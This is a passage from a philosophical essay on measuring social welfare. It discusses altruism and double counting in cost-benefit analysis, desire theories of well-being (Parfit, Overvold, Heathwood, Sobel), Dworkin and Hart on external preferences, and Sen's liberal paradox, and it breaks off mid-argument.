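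Harsanyi's theorem requires every weight to be positive. Giving everyone's s equal weight can therefore conflict with the Pareto principle when that principle applies to total utilities. Suppose an expensive toy would raise a child's s by 3 units and lower each parent's by 2. Each parent values the child's good as much as their own, the parents do not care about each other, and the child cares only about itself.

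| | Change in s | Change in U |
|---|---|---|
| Child | +3 | +3 |
| First parent | −2 | +1 |
| Second parent | −2 | +1 |
| Sum | −1 | +5 |

All three prefer to buy the toy, so by U it is a Pareto improvement. But the sum of s's falls by 1.

The family agrees only because each parent counts the child's gain and ignores the other parent's loss. If each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's s, the change in a parent's total utility would be −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, and with any greater weight both would refuse. Seen this way, their agreement is poor evidence that the family as a whole is better off. Someone who measures welfare by s can accept this without wanting to stop the sale, because a measure of how well people's lives go is not a rule about what they may do. But they have to give up the Pareto principle for total utilities and keep it only for self-regarding ones.

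### Feeling for others and being concerned for them

A sum of s's still has to account for how other people's fortunes affect our own lives. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Ng (1999) distinguished two ways in which one person's welfare, by which he meant happiness, can matter to another. He called it minding when someone is less happy because she feels bad about, say, people suffering in a distant country. He called it concerning when someone chooses what is better for others even though it leaves her less happy overall, after allowing for the warm glow of helping. Ng argued that a measure of social welfare should include the effects of minding and exclude mere concern.

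He made the case with two people. The first cares only about himself. The second has a utility equal to her own welfare plus half of the first person's.

| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | Her utility | Sum of welfares | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The sum of welfares favours x, which Ng thought was clearly better. In x one person has a welfare of 7 and the other 2, while in y one has 6 and the other 2, so any measure that treats the two people alike and rises with their welfare will favour x. The sum of utilities favours y only because it counts the man's welfare one and a half times. The woman prefers x, where her utility is 8 rather than 5, so an observer who chose y out of respect for her altruism would be overruling her.

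But she does care about him, so perhaps his welfare deserves the extra half. Ng answered with the example of laws against child neglect. These should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', but making it count for more would also be a mistake.

Several economists had told Ng that people can't be concerned for others without their own happiness being affected, since anyone who chooses a sacrifice must be happier for having made it. He replied with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell, at minus 1,000 trillion each. Button B gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. If you press neither, everyone goes to hell, including you. You will remember nothing afterwards and never hear of the others again, and two seconds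 is too short to feel much guilt or pride. You will be happier if you press A, yet Ng expected most people to press B. If he is right, people can want others to be happy without getting any happiness from it themselves.

Ng's example of minding is a lottery that decides which of two people must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her and would suffer greatly from her death. Ng thought most people would hope the second person survives. The relatives' grief is a harm to the relatives, so counting it doesn't count her life twice. He objected on this ground to Harsanyi's 1995 suggestion that social welfare should exclude all preferences about what others receive, including kind ones. Ng pointed out that a mother's sorrow at her child's death can be worse for her than starvation. Ronald Dworkin's charge of double counting, which a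 later section discusses, supports an exclusion similar to Harsanyi's.

His distinction gives a plausible answer in a harder case. A rescuer can save either a family of five or twenty people with no close ties. Each of the twenty-five has a preference of strength 1 to live, and each family member has an equally strong preference that each of the other four live. By total utility, saving the family scores 25 and saving the others scores 20. By self-regarding utility, saving the family scores only 5, while saving the others still scores 20. Grief doesn't raise the family's score, because if they all die together, no relative is left to mourn. The family members' concern for one another seems a poor reason to let twenty people die instead of five.

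Ng's rule doesn't give every life equal protection, though. The friendless person in his lottery has a weaker claim to survive because nobody would miss them. People who find that unfair will want to exclude some feelings from the count, as well as mere concern, but that means ignoring real suffering.

### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Governments face the same choice when they decide whether a project is worth its cost. In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates the most that each person would pay for the project, adds up these amounts and compares the total with the cost. Many people would pay for benefits to others. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard. On average, they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

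Bergstrom (2004), who reports this survey in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, uses an example to show what can go wrong when analysts include such amounts. A couple with separate budgets can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month, with a study that only she would use and a lounge that only he would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $200 if we count only what each would pay for their own room, and $300 if we also count what each would pay for the other's.

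If they take the apartment and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and is $25 worse off. Each also cares half as much about the other's loss as about their own, so their concern for each other adds $12.50 to each one's loss. The $300 figure includes each one's pleasure at the other's new room but omits each one's regret at the other's higher rent. An analyst who includes both will find that the couple gains only if the extra rent is below $200, the same limit as if they were selfish.

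The general result assumes what economists call pure altruism, meaning that each person's total utility rises with their own self-regarding utility and does not fall when anyone else's rises. A person's private value for a project is the amount they would pay for it considering only their own benefit. If these private values add up to more than the project's cost, charging each person slightly less than their private value can still cover the cost. Everyone's self-regarding utility then rises, so everyone's total utility rises too. A project that passes this test could therefore benefit everyone, though whether it does depends on how the costs are shared.

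The test is sometimes too strict. The toy fails it because the gain is 3 and the cost is 4, yet all three family members want to buy it. But if the parents could give the child the same 4 units without loss, everyone would prefer that to the toy. The child would gain 4 and each parent's total utility would rise by 2. Bergstrom observes that when a plain transfer would please everyone, even a wasteful project can look like an improvement for all. He therefore starts from situations where no such transfer is available. Under some technical assumptions, private values then give the right direction of change. If people's private values for a little more of a public good add up to less than it costs, no increase in that good can benefit everyone.

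### The value of safety

Much of this debate concerns the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, and an analyst can use that figure to judge safety measures. As Andersson and Lindberg (2009) explain, Bergstrom showed in 1982 that this value is the same under pure altruism as under self-interest alone.

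Whether payments for other people's safety should count in full depends on the kind of altruism behind them. In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, Jones-Lee (1991) proved within a utilitarian framework that they should if and only if the altruism is exclusively safety-focused. A safety-focused altruist cares about other people's safety but is indifferent to everything else that affects their utility.

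Suppose two neighbours have the same valuations as the couple in the apartment and face the same $250 cost, this time for a safety barrier, but neither cares how much money the other has left. Each would pay $100 for their own safety and $50 for the other's. If they split the cost equally, each pays $125 for something they value at $150, so both gain. The couple differed only in that they minded each other's expense.

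Most people's concern probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to a wider range of concerns and derived a multiplier for the value of life. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, explains that this multiplier implies analyses that ignore altruism have undervalued life if people care more about others' safety than about their wealth, and overvalued it if the reverse is true, because every safety measure costs other people money.

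Measured by s, however, each neighbour has paid $125 for $100 worth of safety and is worse off. Someone who follows Ng in excluding mere concern would therefore reject the barrier that both neighbours want, unless each is happier knowing that the other is safe.

### What to ask in a survey

According to Bergstrom, the economist Paul Milgrom took the argument about double counting further in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), holding that the right measure of a project's benefits is the sum of private values. Several environmental economists found this hard to accept. Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as one based on any other motive. He may be right about that, but the couple's mistake was to count each other's benefits and leave out each other's costs, which would be a mistake whatever their motives.

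A survey can avoid this mistake by telling people what others will pay. In *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, Johansson and Kriström (2021) consider a pure altruist who believes that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them. Others then end up no better or worse off, so the altruist has no reason to pay more than her private value.

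Many surveys instead ask people to vote on a project at a fixed price that everyone would pay. In a numerical example from Johansson and Kriström, the project's private value is about 198 to the altruist and about 394 to the other person. She would vote for it at any price up to about 264, a third more than her private value, because the other person would still be paying less than it is worth to him. If he cares more about money, so that the project is worth less to him than to her, she votes yes only up to about 159. Asking her the most she would pay, while telling her what others pay, could avoid the problem, but open questions give people a reason to exaggerate. Johansson and Kriström found no advice on handling altruism in two leading sets of guidance for such surveys.

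Some evidence suggests that people think about what others will have to pay. *The value of private safety versus the value of public safety* (1996) compares respondents who could buy a safety device for their own cars with respondents who could pay for better roads that reduced the risk by the same amount. People were willing to pay more for the device. This would be puzzling if they simply added the value of other people's safety to their own. It makes sense if some of them disliked making others pay for a programme that those people might not want, though other explanations, such as distrust of public programmes, would fit too.

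Finkel and Johnson defend the opposite approach. They ask people to judge large life-saving regulations as a whole, and they see the influence of altruism and "shared purpose" on the answers as an advantage. If respondents take into account what a regulation costs everyone, their answers avoid the couple's mistake. But each answer is then one person's view of what a life is worth to society, and such views should be averaged rather than added, because adding them would bring back the double counting.

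The argument against counting altruism is also weaker when the analyst has not already counted the benefit that altruists care about. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask what people would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes, a bird that most of them will never see. He thinks the right question is how large a tax increase people would accept for themselves and others like them. Including what they would pay for the cranes' sake does not count any other person's private value twice, and it would double count the cranes' welfare only if the analyst had already included it.

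## Can a person's own good be separated from what they want for others?

To add up self-regarding utilities, we first have to separate them from the total utilities that guide people's choices. Suppose Ann's total utility is s₁ + 0.5s₂, where s₁ is her self-regarding utility and s₂ is Bob's. We can hold everything about Bob's life fixed, vary only hers, and see how strongly she prefers one life to another. This requires already knowing which facts belong to her life. The answer is clear for her own health and for Bob's, but less clear for her son's career or the fate of a forest she has campaigned for. Greaves and Lederman mostly take this division as given.

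### The stranger and the father

If satisfying any of a person's desires makes that person's life go better, then so does satisfying their desires about strangers. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. The theory implies that the recovery was good for Parfit. He found this implausible, and most people will probably agree.

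Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, argued that self-sacrifice is impossible if people's interests consist in whatever they most want to do, all things considered. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest, but on this theory every voluntary and informed act is in the agent's interest. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, retells Overvold's example of a father who cannot afford college for his four sons and arranges to die so that his life insurance will pay for it. The father knows exactly what he is giving up, yet the theory implies that he does what is best for himself.

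Heathwood thinks a desire theory can avoid this result without leaving out any desires. On the theory Overvold attacked, the better life for the father is the one he prefers as a whole when he makes his choice. Heathwood instead adds up the desires the father satisfies within each life and subtracts those he fails to satisfy, whenever he has them, giving more weight to stronger desires. Suppose his sons' education is worth 100 to him. If he lived on, he would satisfy desires worth 400 and fail to satisfy desires worth 50. The longer life then scores 350 and the shorter one 100, so his choice leaves him 250 worse off.

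Heathwood denies that a fully informed person would always prefer the life that satisfies more of their desires. People put off going to the dentist even when they know that going would satisfy their desires better in the long run. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she enjoys luxury while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer minds their misery. In the second, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she no longer cares that they do. She may well choose the second, even though the first would satisfy her desires better.

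The father gives up future satisfactions, so Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that is over in one evening. Alice wants to go dancing but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so it seems she wanted to be there more than at the disco, and got more of what she wanted. Heathwood replies that the value of an evening at the disco depends on the desires she would have had there, such as wanting to hear the next song. Those desires might have been stronger than any she had in the kitchen. If we stipulate instead that she would have spent the whole night wishing she were in the kitchen, it is no longer clear that she gave anything up.

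This answers Overvold's claim that self-sacrifice is impossible, but it does not give us s. The father's good still includes 100 for his sons' education, so a sum over the family would count that education in both his total and theirs. The stranger's recovery would still count as good for someone who never heard of it. The father's death also no longer counts as a sacrifice if he has only a month to live. If that month would satisfy desires worth 20, dying is better for him by 80, although most people would say he gave up his last month for his sons.

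### Three places to draw the line

Parfit preferred what he called the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. These desires can be about more than one's experiences, so on this theory someone who strongly wants her friends not to deceive her is worse off if they do, even if she never finds out.

Overvold proposed a stricter test in 1982. According to Sobel (1998) in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, it counts a desire only if the desired outcome logically requires the person to exist at the time it obtains. Ann's desire to eat a strawberry therefore counts, but her desire that a stranger recover does not, because the stranger can recover even if she doesn't exist. The test seemed to count the desire that one's spouse be happy, since nobody can have a spouse without existing. Overvold therefore added that the reason for the desire must be the person's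 own essential involvement in the outcome.

A third rule counts a desire only if the person knows whether it has been satisfied, but the desire can be about anything.

The three rules give different answers about whether an event affects how well Ann's life goes:

| Event | Counts only desires about her own life | Counts only desires that require her existence | Counts only desires whose outcome she knows |
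|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger recovers and she never hears of it | no | no | no |
| Her team wins while she watches | no | no | yes |
| Her friends deceive her and she never finds out | yes | yes | no |
| After her death, her mistakes as a parent ruin her children's lives | yes | no | no |
| She keeps a costly promise | yes | yes | yes |

All three rules give the plausible answer about the stranger but have trouble with the promise, a problem Sobel raised for Overvold's test. A person's goal of keeping her own promises essentially involves her, yet people usually think of duties as limits on the pursuit of their own good. If Ann gives up a holiday purely because she promised to help someone move house, she satisfies her strongest desire about her own conduct, so the rules imply that she lost nothing.

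We could deal with promises by removing moral preferences separately. Sobel argues that this isn't enough because people also care about a country, a team or a department more than its success benefits them. He imagines someone who develops a wish to maximise the well-being of everyone named David. The wish isn't a moral one, and satisfying it doesn't make that person's own life go better.

Heathwood objects that Overvold's test leaves out too much. If a fan's greatest wish tonight is for her team to win, and it does, he asks how any theory of welfare could deny that the night went well for her in at least that respect. But the example is persuasive partly because the fan enjoys the win. If she slept through the match and died before hearing the result, it is much less clear that the win did her any good. Ng's category of minding already includes such enjoyment in a person's own welfare,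 so we can count the enjoyment without counting the desire itself.

### A child's success and a life's cause

A parent's wish for a child to do well seems to be partly about the child and partly about the parent. Parfit separated the two with a pair of cases about an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. In one, an avalanche kills a child. The exile might say that he wanted to live the life of someone whose children do well, but Parfit denied that this is a desire about his own life. He compared it to the fact that Confucius lived on a planet where a man later cut his cheek while shaving. This becomes true when the man cuts himself, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

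In the other case, the exile had tried to give his children a good start, and they do badly partly because of his mistakes. One of them is unemployable because of the education the exile chose. Parfit thought this does make the exile's life worse, because he had wanted to be a successful parent and was not.

Sobel suggests that Overvold's test could measure the two parts of such a wish by asking how much more it matters to someone to bring about or witness an outcome than for the outcome simply to occur. Suppose Ann has campaigned for thirty years to save a forest. We assign 0 to its destruction and 10 to its rescue through her own work. She is indifferent between other people certainly saving it and an 80 per cent chance of saving it herself, with destruction otherwise. Its rescue by others is therefore assigned 8, and only the remaining 2 belong to her own good.

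The method gives the full 10 to a vain campaigner who would as soon see the forest destroyed as saved by a rival, and 0 to a selfless campaigner who doesn't mind who saves it. It therefore implies that the selfless campaigner gains nothing from the success of her life's work except any pleasure it gives her. This fits badly with the case of the exile, whose life seems worse because his efforts failed, whether or not he wanted the credit. Thirty wasted years seem bad for the selfless campaigner too. Someone might still accept the result as simply what being selfless means.

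We could instead give a cause more weight in a person's own good the more of her life she has built around it. This would explain why the wasted years matter, but it would bring back Overvold's problem. The more Ann gave up for the forest, the more its rescue would benefit her, so a large enough sacrifice could leave her better off overall.

### Wishes about what happens after death

Suppose the exile's children do badly only after he has died. Parfit argued that this too makes his life worse. The exile would never have learned of their failure anyway, and his death only makes that certain. If his ignorance does not protect him from the harm while he is alive, it is hard to see why his death should. Their failure means that one of his main efforts failed, which makes it true that he had a worse life without changing anything he experienced.

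The argument is convincing to anyone who accepts that undetected deception harms people. Someone who thinks that a person's good depends only on what she knows can reject it, but must then say that friends who deceive her perfectly do her no harm. Overvold's test excludes all outcomes after death, because they can happen without the person existing. Sobel doubts that this is always right, and gives the example of someone who wants her estate to be well managed after she dies.

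If Parfit is right, a measure of welfare that covers past lives cannot ignore the dead. Suppose a woman spent her life planting an orchard that she hoped would outlast her, and her grandchildren want to sell it to a builder. Selling it would make her life a little less successful, and we would have to weigh that against what the grandchildren gain. But the Success Theory would not count all her wishes. If she also wanted her grandchildren to become farmers, that wish would not count towards her own good, because it is about their lives. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) mentions deep ecologists who may want nature to remain untouched even if no human is there to see it. That wish would not count towards their own good either.

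### Should morality weigh only a person's own good?

Sobel doubts that a person's own good is the right thing to promote on her behalf, wherever we draw its boundary. Someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career, without thinking that saving the forest is better for her. A friend who could bring about either, and who went by her own good, would help her career against her considered wishes, supposedly for her sake. Sobel compares this to a waiter who, when a customer orders a salad, asks what she would want if health were no concern and brings her the ice cream she names.

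Preference theories seemed attractive because satisfying people's preferences both makes their lives go better and lets them decide for themselves what matters. These aims can conflict if satisfying some preferences doesn't benefit the person who has them. Sobel imagines someone alone on a desert island, where her choices affect nobody else. If morality requires us to promote well-being, she has a duty to do what is best for herself, even if she cares more about something else. Heathwood's theory does not avoid the conflict, because the father's considered preference is still to give up the life that would be better for him.

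We could weigh everything that people want instead, but that can be unfair to people who already care about fairness. Sobel takes up an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake for himself. Desdemona would happily eat it all if her share would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks that an even split is fair. A planner who chooses the midpoint between the outcomes they prefer gives her a quarter. If she accepts this as the moral result and comes to prefer it, the next midpoint gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing.

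In Sobel's view, Desdemona said how she would divide the cake, when the planner needed to know what to count on her behalf. Sobel's autonomy principle lets an informed person "decide for herself where she wants to throw the weight that is her due", provided she understands how the procedure will combine her answer with everyone else's. Desdemona would then ask for the whole cake, as Iago does, and each would get half. The principle does not fix how much weight each person is due, so we would still need a common scale.

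People could then decide whether to count their altruism. Gandhi, who wants his own life and Bundy's to count equally, would put forward only his own s. Ann might put forward her concern for the forest. Sobel does not offer the principle as an account of well-being. A climber who wants to reach a summit without help would not ask anyone to give her goal weight, though reaching it could make her life go better.

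The principle does give people a reason to act strategically. If Ann expects plenty of other people to support the forest, she can give her own weight to good coffee and perhaps get both. Sobel suggests letting people withhold weight from something they care about, but not give weight to something they don't care about for its own sake. This would stop some false claims, but it would not stop Ann, because she does like good coffee.

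Amartya Sen raises a more serious objection. An idealist may be ready to give up all his well-being for a cause, but others still shouldn't ignore his well-being when the cause is safe. If he puts all his weight behind the cause, the autonomy principle seems to allow a sadist to hurt him. Sobel calls this a powerful objection and suggests that a person's basic needs should perhaps always count, while more optional goods, such as great coffee, count only if the person chooses to include them. This seems right about the idealist, but it means that other people must decide which parts of his good are basic. That is easier than deciding what belongs to his good as a whole, because food and freedom from pain are clearer cases than a life's cause.

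### An agent that wants only paperclips

Writers on artificial intelligence often imagine an AI system that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose one such system, Clippy, has broken down. If we repair it, it will make 1,000 more paperclips, but if we melt it down, we can make 1,200. Clippy would prefer that we melt it down. It cares about its own survival only as a means to paperclips, and it has no wish to enjoy them or to be the one who makes them.

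The Success Theory and Overvold's test both imply that nothing is good or bad for Clippy, because none of its basic desires are about its own life. Its s is the same whatever happens, so someone who adds up s's has no reason to help it. If we count its U instead, or follow the autonomy principle, we would have reason to make paperclips for it, even on a distant planet it will never hear about. If we count only desires whose outcome it knows, we would have reason to send it news of paperclips that already exist, although Clippy would not give up a single paperclip to receive that news.

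The Success Theory also makes a person's good depend heavily on small differences in what they want. Tomasik imagines a universe whose only inhabitant, Chris, cares only about what he sees as his ethical obligation to build domino towers. Chris wants to build the towers himself, so his desire is about his own life and the theory counts it. If he only wanted the towers to exist, the theory would imply that nothing is good for him. It would be odd if we owed Chris help in the first case and nothing in the second.

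If we refuse to make paperclips for Clippy, it could complain that we are imposing our view of what is worth giving. Ann could make the same complaint if we advanced her career and let the forest burn. But few people would spend much on paperclips that nobody will ever use, while many would give up something to save Ann's forest even if they did not care about forests themselves. This may be partly because Ann has spent years on the forest and would grieve if it burned. If we imagine that Clippy also hopes and grieves, its request becomes harder to refuse, but then Clippy also has a life that can go better or worse for it. This suggests that much of our willingness to help others with what they care about depends on their having a good of their own, even when what they ask for is not part of that good.

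## Should preferences about how other people live be excluded?

Ann can want a forest saved without wanting anyone to live differently. Many other-regarding preferences are more intrusive, such as wanting one's neighbours to worship another god, read other books or move to another town. If a measure of welfare includes these preferences, it can count a minority's way of life as a loss for society when a large enough majority objects to it.

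Bernard Williams imagined an intolerant majority who find it very disagreeable merely to know that a certain minority lives among them. If removing the minority would give each member of the majority 1 unit of utility and take 10,000 from each member of the minority, removal would increase total utility once the majority was more than 10,000 times as large. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, answered a similar case by saying that no real Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that nobody's hatred has to be unusually strong, because we can imagine more haters or fewer victims. Giving the hatred a tenth of its normal weight would not solve the problem, because removal would still be justified once the majority was more than 100,000 times as large.

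### Dworkin's argument

The best-known argument for excluding preferences about how other people live is in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). It grew out of a dispute over law schools that favoured minority applicants. In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin defended these schools by arguing that nobody has an absolute right to a place, and that schools test applicants' intelligence only because doing so seems useful to society. A defender of segregation could also claim that excluding black applicants was useful to society, so Dworkin needed a way to tell the two arguments apart.

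He starts by separating two kinds of preference. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about the goods and opportunities that other people receive. In an example from The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, my wish to be rich is personal, and my wish that someone else be poor is external. A white applicant who wants black applicants excluded has a personal preference if he wants this because it improves his own chances, and an external one if he wants it because he despises black people. The distinction needs a narrow definition of goods because, as Chang observes, if goods include the satisfaction of external preferences, then every external preference is also a personal one.

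Dworkin then argues that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Utilitarianism appeals to people largely because it gives everyone's wishes the same weight. Once external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much other people like them or respect their way of life.

Ronald Dworkin concludes that counting external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, denies some people equal concern and respect. If these preferences decide the outcome, officials can't justify the policy to the losers by saying that it treated them as equals.

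The remedy in principle is to count only personal preferences, but officials can't do this because a vote shows what someone wants but not why. Dworkin therefore gives people rights to the liberties that external preferences are most likely to threaten. Many people disapprove on moral grounds of homosexuality, contraception, pornography or support for the Communist party, so sexual freedom and freedom of speech need protection. The freedom to drive both ways on Lexington Avenue doesn't need protection, because personal preferences are enough to explain why people would restrict it.

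Rights of this kind hold even when restricting a liberty would raise total welfare. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, contrasts a goal-based defence of pornography, that censorship would do more harm in the long run, with a rights-based defence, that censorship wrongs people even if the community would be better off without pornography.

### Does anything get counted twice?

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, attacked this argument in his 1979 essay *Between Utility and Rights* (reprinted in *Rights*, Nino 1992). He discussed Dworkin's example of a swimming pool that some people want for themselves and some non-swimmers want for the swimmers' sake.

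Suppose a town can build either a pool or a theatre. Forty people want to use the pool, fifty want to use the theatre, and twenty would use neither but want the swimmers to have their pool. If all the preferences are equally strong, the pool wins 60 to 50 when we count every preference but loses 40 to 50 when we count only personal ones. Dworkin would say that the larger count gives the swimmers' wishes extra weight. Hart replies that each of the 110 people counts once, and that leaving out the twenty would undercount them.

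Both descriptions fit the figures. Each person's preferences count once, but the swimmers' enjoyment gets more weight than the theatregoers', as Bob's life did in the sum of his and Ann's total utilities. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the sum should give equal weight to people's preferences or to their lives. Chang concludes that the charge of double counting begs the question, since it convinces only those who already think external preferences should not count. Dworkin later said he had used the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

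The charge of double counting fits hostile preferences even less well. People who want homosexuality to be illegal are not supporting anyone else's claim to some good, so their preferences don't count anything a second time. Hart argues that these preferences are wrong because of their content, since they would take away other people's freedom. He also denies that losing to such a majority always means being treated as inferior. The majority may think the minority mistaken or sinful and still regard them as equals. The minority may lose simply because they are too few, and they may win later, as English reformers did in 1967 when, after several defeats, they got Parliament to change the law on homosexuality.

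Hart thinks that people forbidden to practise their religion complain chiefly about losing that freedom, and only secondarily, if at all, about unequal treatment. If inequality were the main wrong, a tyrant who banned every religion would do less wrong than one who banned a single religion. By contrast, when a Brahmin has two votes and an Untouchable has one, which is a real case of double counting, giving everyone one vote removes the injustice.

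Dworkin's argument also makes rights depend on prejudice. If hostility to homosexuality disappeared, the argument would no longer support a right to sexual freedom. It also wouldn't protect anyone from a dictator who never claimed to serve the general welfare. Dworkin offered it as only one possible ground for rights, so these gaps don't contradict his view. Personal preferences can threaten freedom too, for example when people want to suppress a speech because it might harm their business. Hart concludes that some liberties need protection simply because they matter so much to the people who have them.

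He seems right about bans, but hostile content does not explain every case. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and even more pleased when white people do. Suppose that 1,000 such people watch a scholarship competition, and that each gains 0.02 units of utility if a black applicant wins and 0.03 if a white applicant does. The scholarship is worth 12 units to the black applicant, who is poor, and 5 to the white one. Total utility is then 12 + 20 = 32 if the black applicant wins and 5 + 30 = 35 if the white applicant does. Nobody wishes anyone harm, but a slight difference in the spectators' sympathy outweighs a large difference in the applicants' need. The problem here is that being popular gives a person extra weight, which is close to Dworkin's original complaint.

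### Personal preferences that depend on prejudice

A white student may want to study only with other white students. This preference is personal because it concerns the company he keeps, but he may have it only because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin therefore treats it as external and excludes it. According to Hart, Dworkin does count the preference of a white applicant who wants black competitors excluded purely to improve his own chances.

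Counting white applicants' self-interested preference for a place may do less harm than it seems. If a place is worth the same to whoever gets it, excluding black applicants moves places from some people to others without raising total welfare. Prejudice, including the wish for white classmates, could then determine whether exclusion increases the total.

Dworkin also classes as a personal preference a black man's wish for schools to favour black applicants so that there will be more black lawyers. This is less convincing, because someone can want more black lawyers without expecting to need one. The wish then looks like an external preference, though one with a better aim.

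To test whether a preference depends on prejudice, we could ask whether the person would still have it without his own prejudices. A student who wants classmates who speak his language still would, so his preference passes the test. We should not also suppose that other people's prejudices are gone. If a black student wants to attend a mostly black university because he expects hostility elsewhere, he would lose that preference in a world without prejudice, but discounting it would penalize him for other people's contempt.

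This narrower test misses a landlord who has no prejudice himself but turns away black tenants because his white tenants would leave. He would lose money by accepting them, so counting his loss indirectly counts his tenants' prejudice. Chang cites a 1984 decision in which the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state could not take custody of a child from a divorced mother on the grounds that she had married a man of another race. The Court held that the law could not give effect to private bias, even indirectly. On that principle, the landlord's loss should not count, but the black student's preference still could, since the student is only protecting himself from other people's bias.

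### Benevolence and political conviction

Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences about other people's lives as well as hostile ones. Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that arguments for welfare programmes, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences.

Leaving out taxpayers' wish to help poor families need not change whether the sum favours redistribution. If $100 is worth 5 units of utility to a poor family and 1 unit to a taxpayer, personal preferences alone favour moving the money. Excluding external preferences matters more when the sum does not include those who would benefit. If animals are left out, for example, a law against cruel farming has little support except people's concern for animals, which is an external preference.

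Excluding external preferences, both supportive and hostile, can also help a group whose allies' preferences are no longer counted. Hart suggests that the support of liberal heterosexuals may have been decisive in passing the 1967 reform. Counting only personal preferences would have excluded that support, but it would also have excluded other people's disapproval of homosexuality, so homosexuals' own wishes would have met much less opposition.

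Political convictions raise a different problem, because they can be about how preferences should be counted. In his essay on pornography, Dworkin considers a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian must therefore regard the Nazi's theory as false and can't treat his preference as neutrally as a taste in food.

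Others doubt that counting the Nazi's preference would be a contradiction. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) notes that if this preference won, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim that his theory of justice is true. Chang agrees that a utilitarian could consistently reject a theory, try to talk people out of it and still count their wish to see it in force. But he finds this position awkward. The utilitarian would be making some people worse off to carry out a theory he thinks false, merely because it is popular.

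Chang adds that Dworkin's reasoning excludes too many preferences, because it rules out those based on any political theory other than utilitarianism, including Rawls's egalitarian one. Chang also objects that it fails to exclude the spectators' greater sympathy for white applicants, which need not rest on any theory.

A better reason to leave political convictions out of the sum is that people do not usually offer them as preferences. Someone who opposes the death penalty thinks it is wrong, and would not want officials to treat her view as one more taste to satisfy. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to base his own judgement about welfare partly on Barry's. People can still argue for and vote on a conviction that is left out of the sum. But Dworkin's rights do restrict what a majority may enact, because he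 regards a majority vote as the nearest practical equivalent of a utilitarian count.

### Respect for autonomous preferences

Another objection is that what a preference is about should not determine whether it counts. If preferences deserve weight because they express a person's own considered choices, any autonomous preference seems to deserve respect. Suppose a retired nurse decides after long thought to devote herself to improving prison conditions. A measure that counts her wish for a warm bath but ignores her wish for better prisons shows little respect for her choices. Sobel's autonomy principle would let her direct the weight she gets in the aggregate toward helping the prisoners.

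But respect for autonomy also gives a reason to exclude some preferences. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, Joel Feinberg excluded moralistic preferences because laws based on them take away their victims' autonomy. Someone may have thought carefully before wishing that other adults not read certain books, but we can satisfy that wish only by taking the decision away from those adults. We can satisfy the nurse's wish without overriding the prisoners, because they want better conditions too.

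One compromise would let each person decide certain matters in their own life and count other people's autonomous preferences on all other matters. Amartya Sen showed that even a very small private sphere of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Sen's liberal paradox

There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and there are two possible readers, Lewd and Prude. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences in full, from best to worst:

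- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, no one reads it.
- Prude: no one reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude dislikes such books, but he thinks it is less dangerous to read it himself than to let Lewd read it, according to a restatement in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009).

Suppose that each of them may decide whether to read the book.

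1. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and no one reading it, only Lewd's own reading is at stake. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and no one reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake. He prefers not to, so "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

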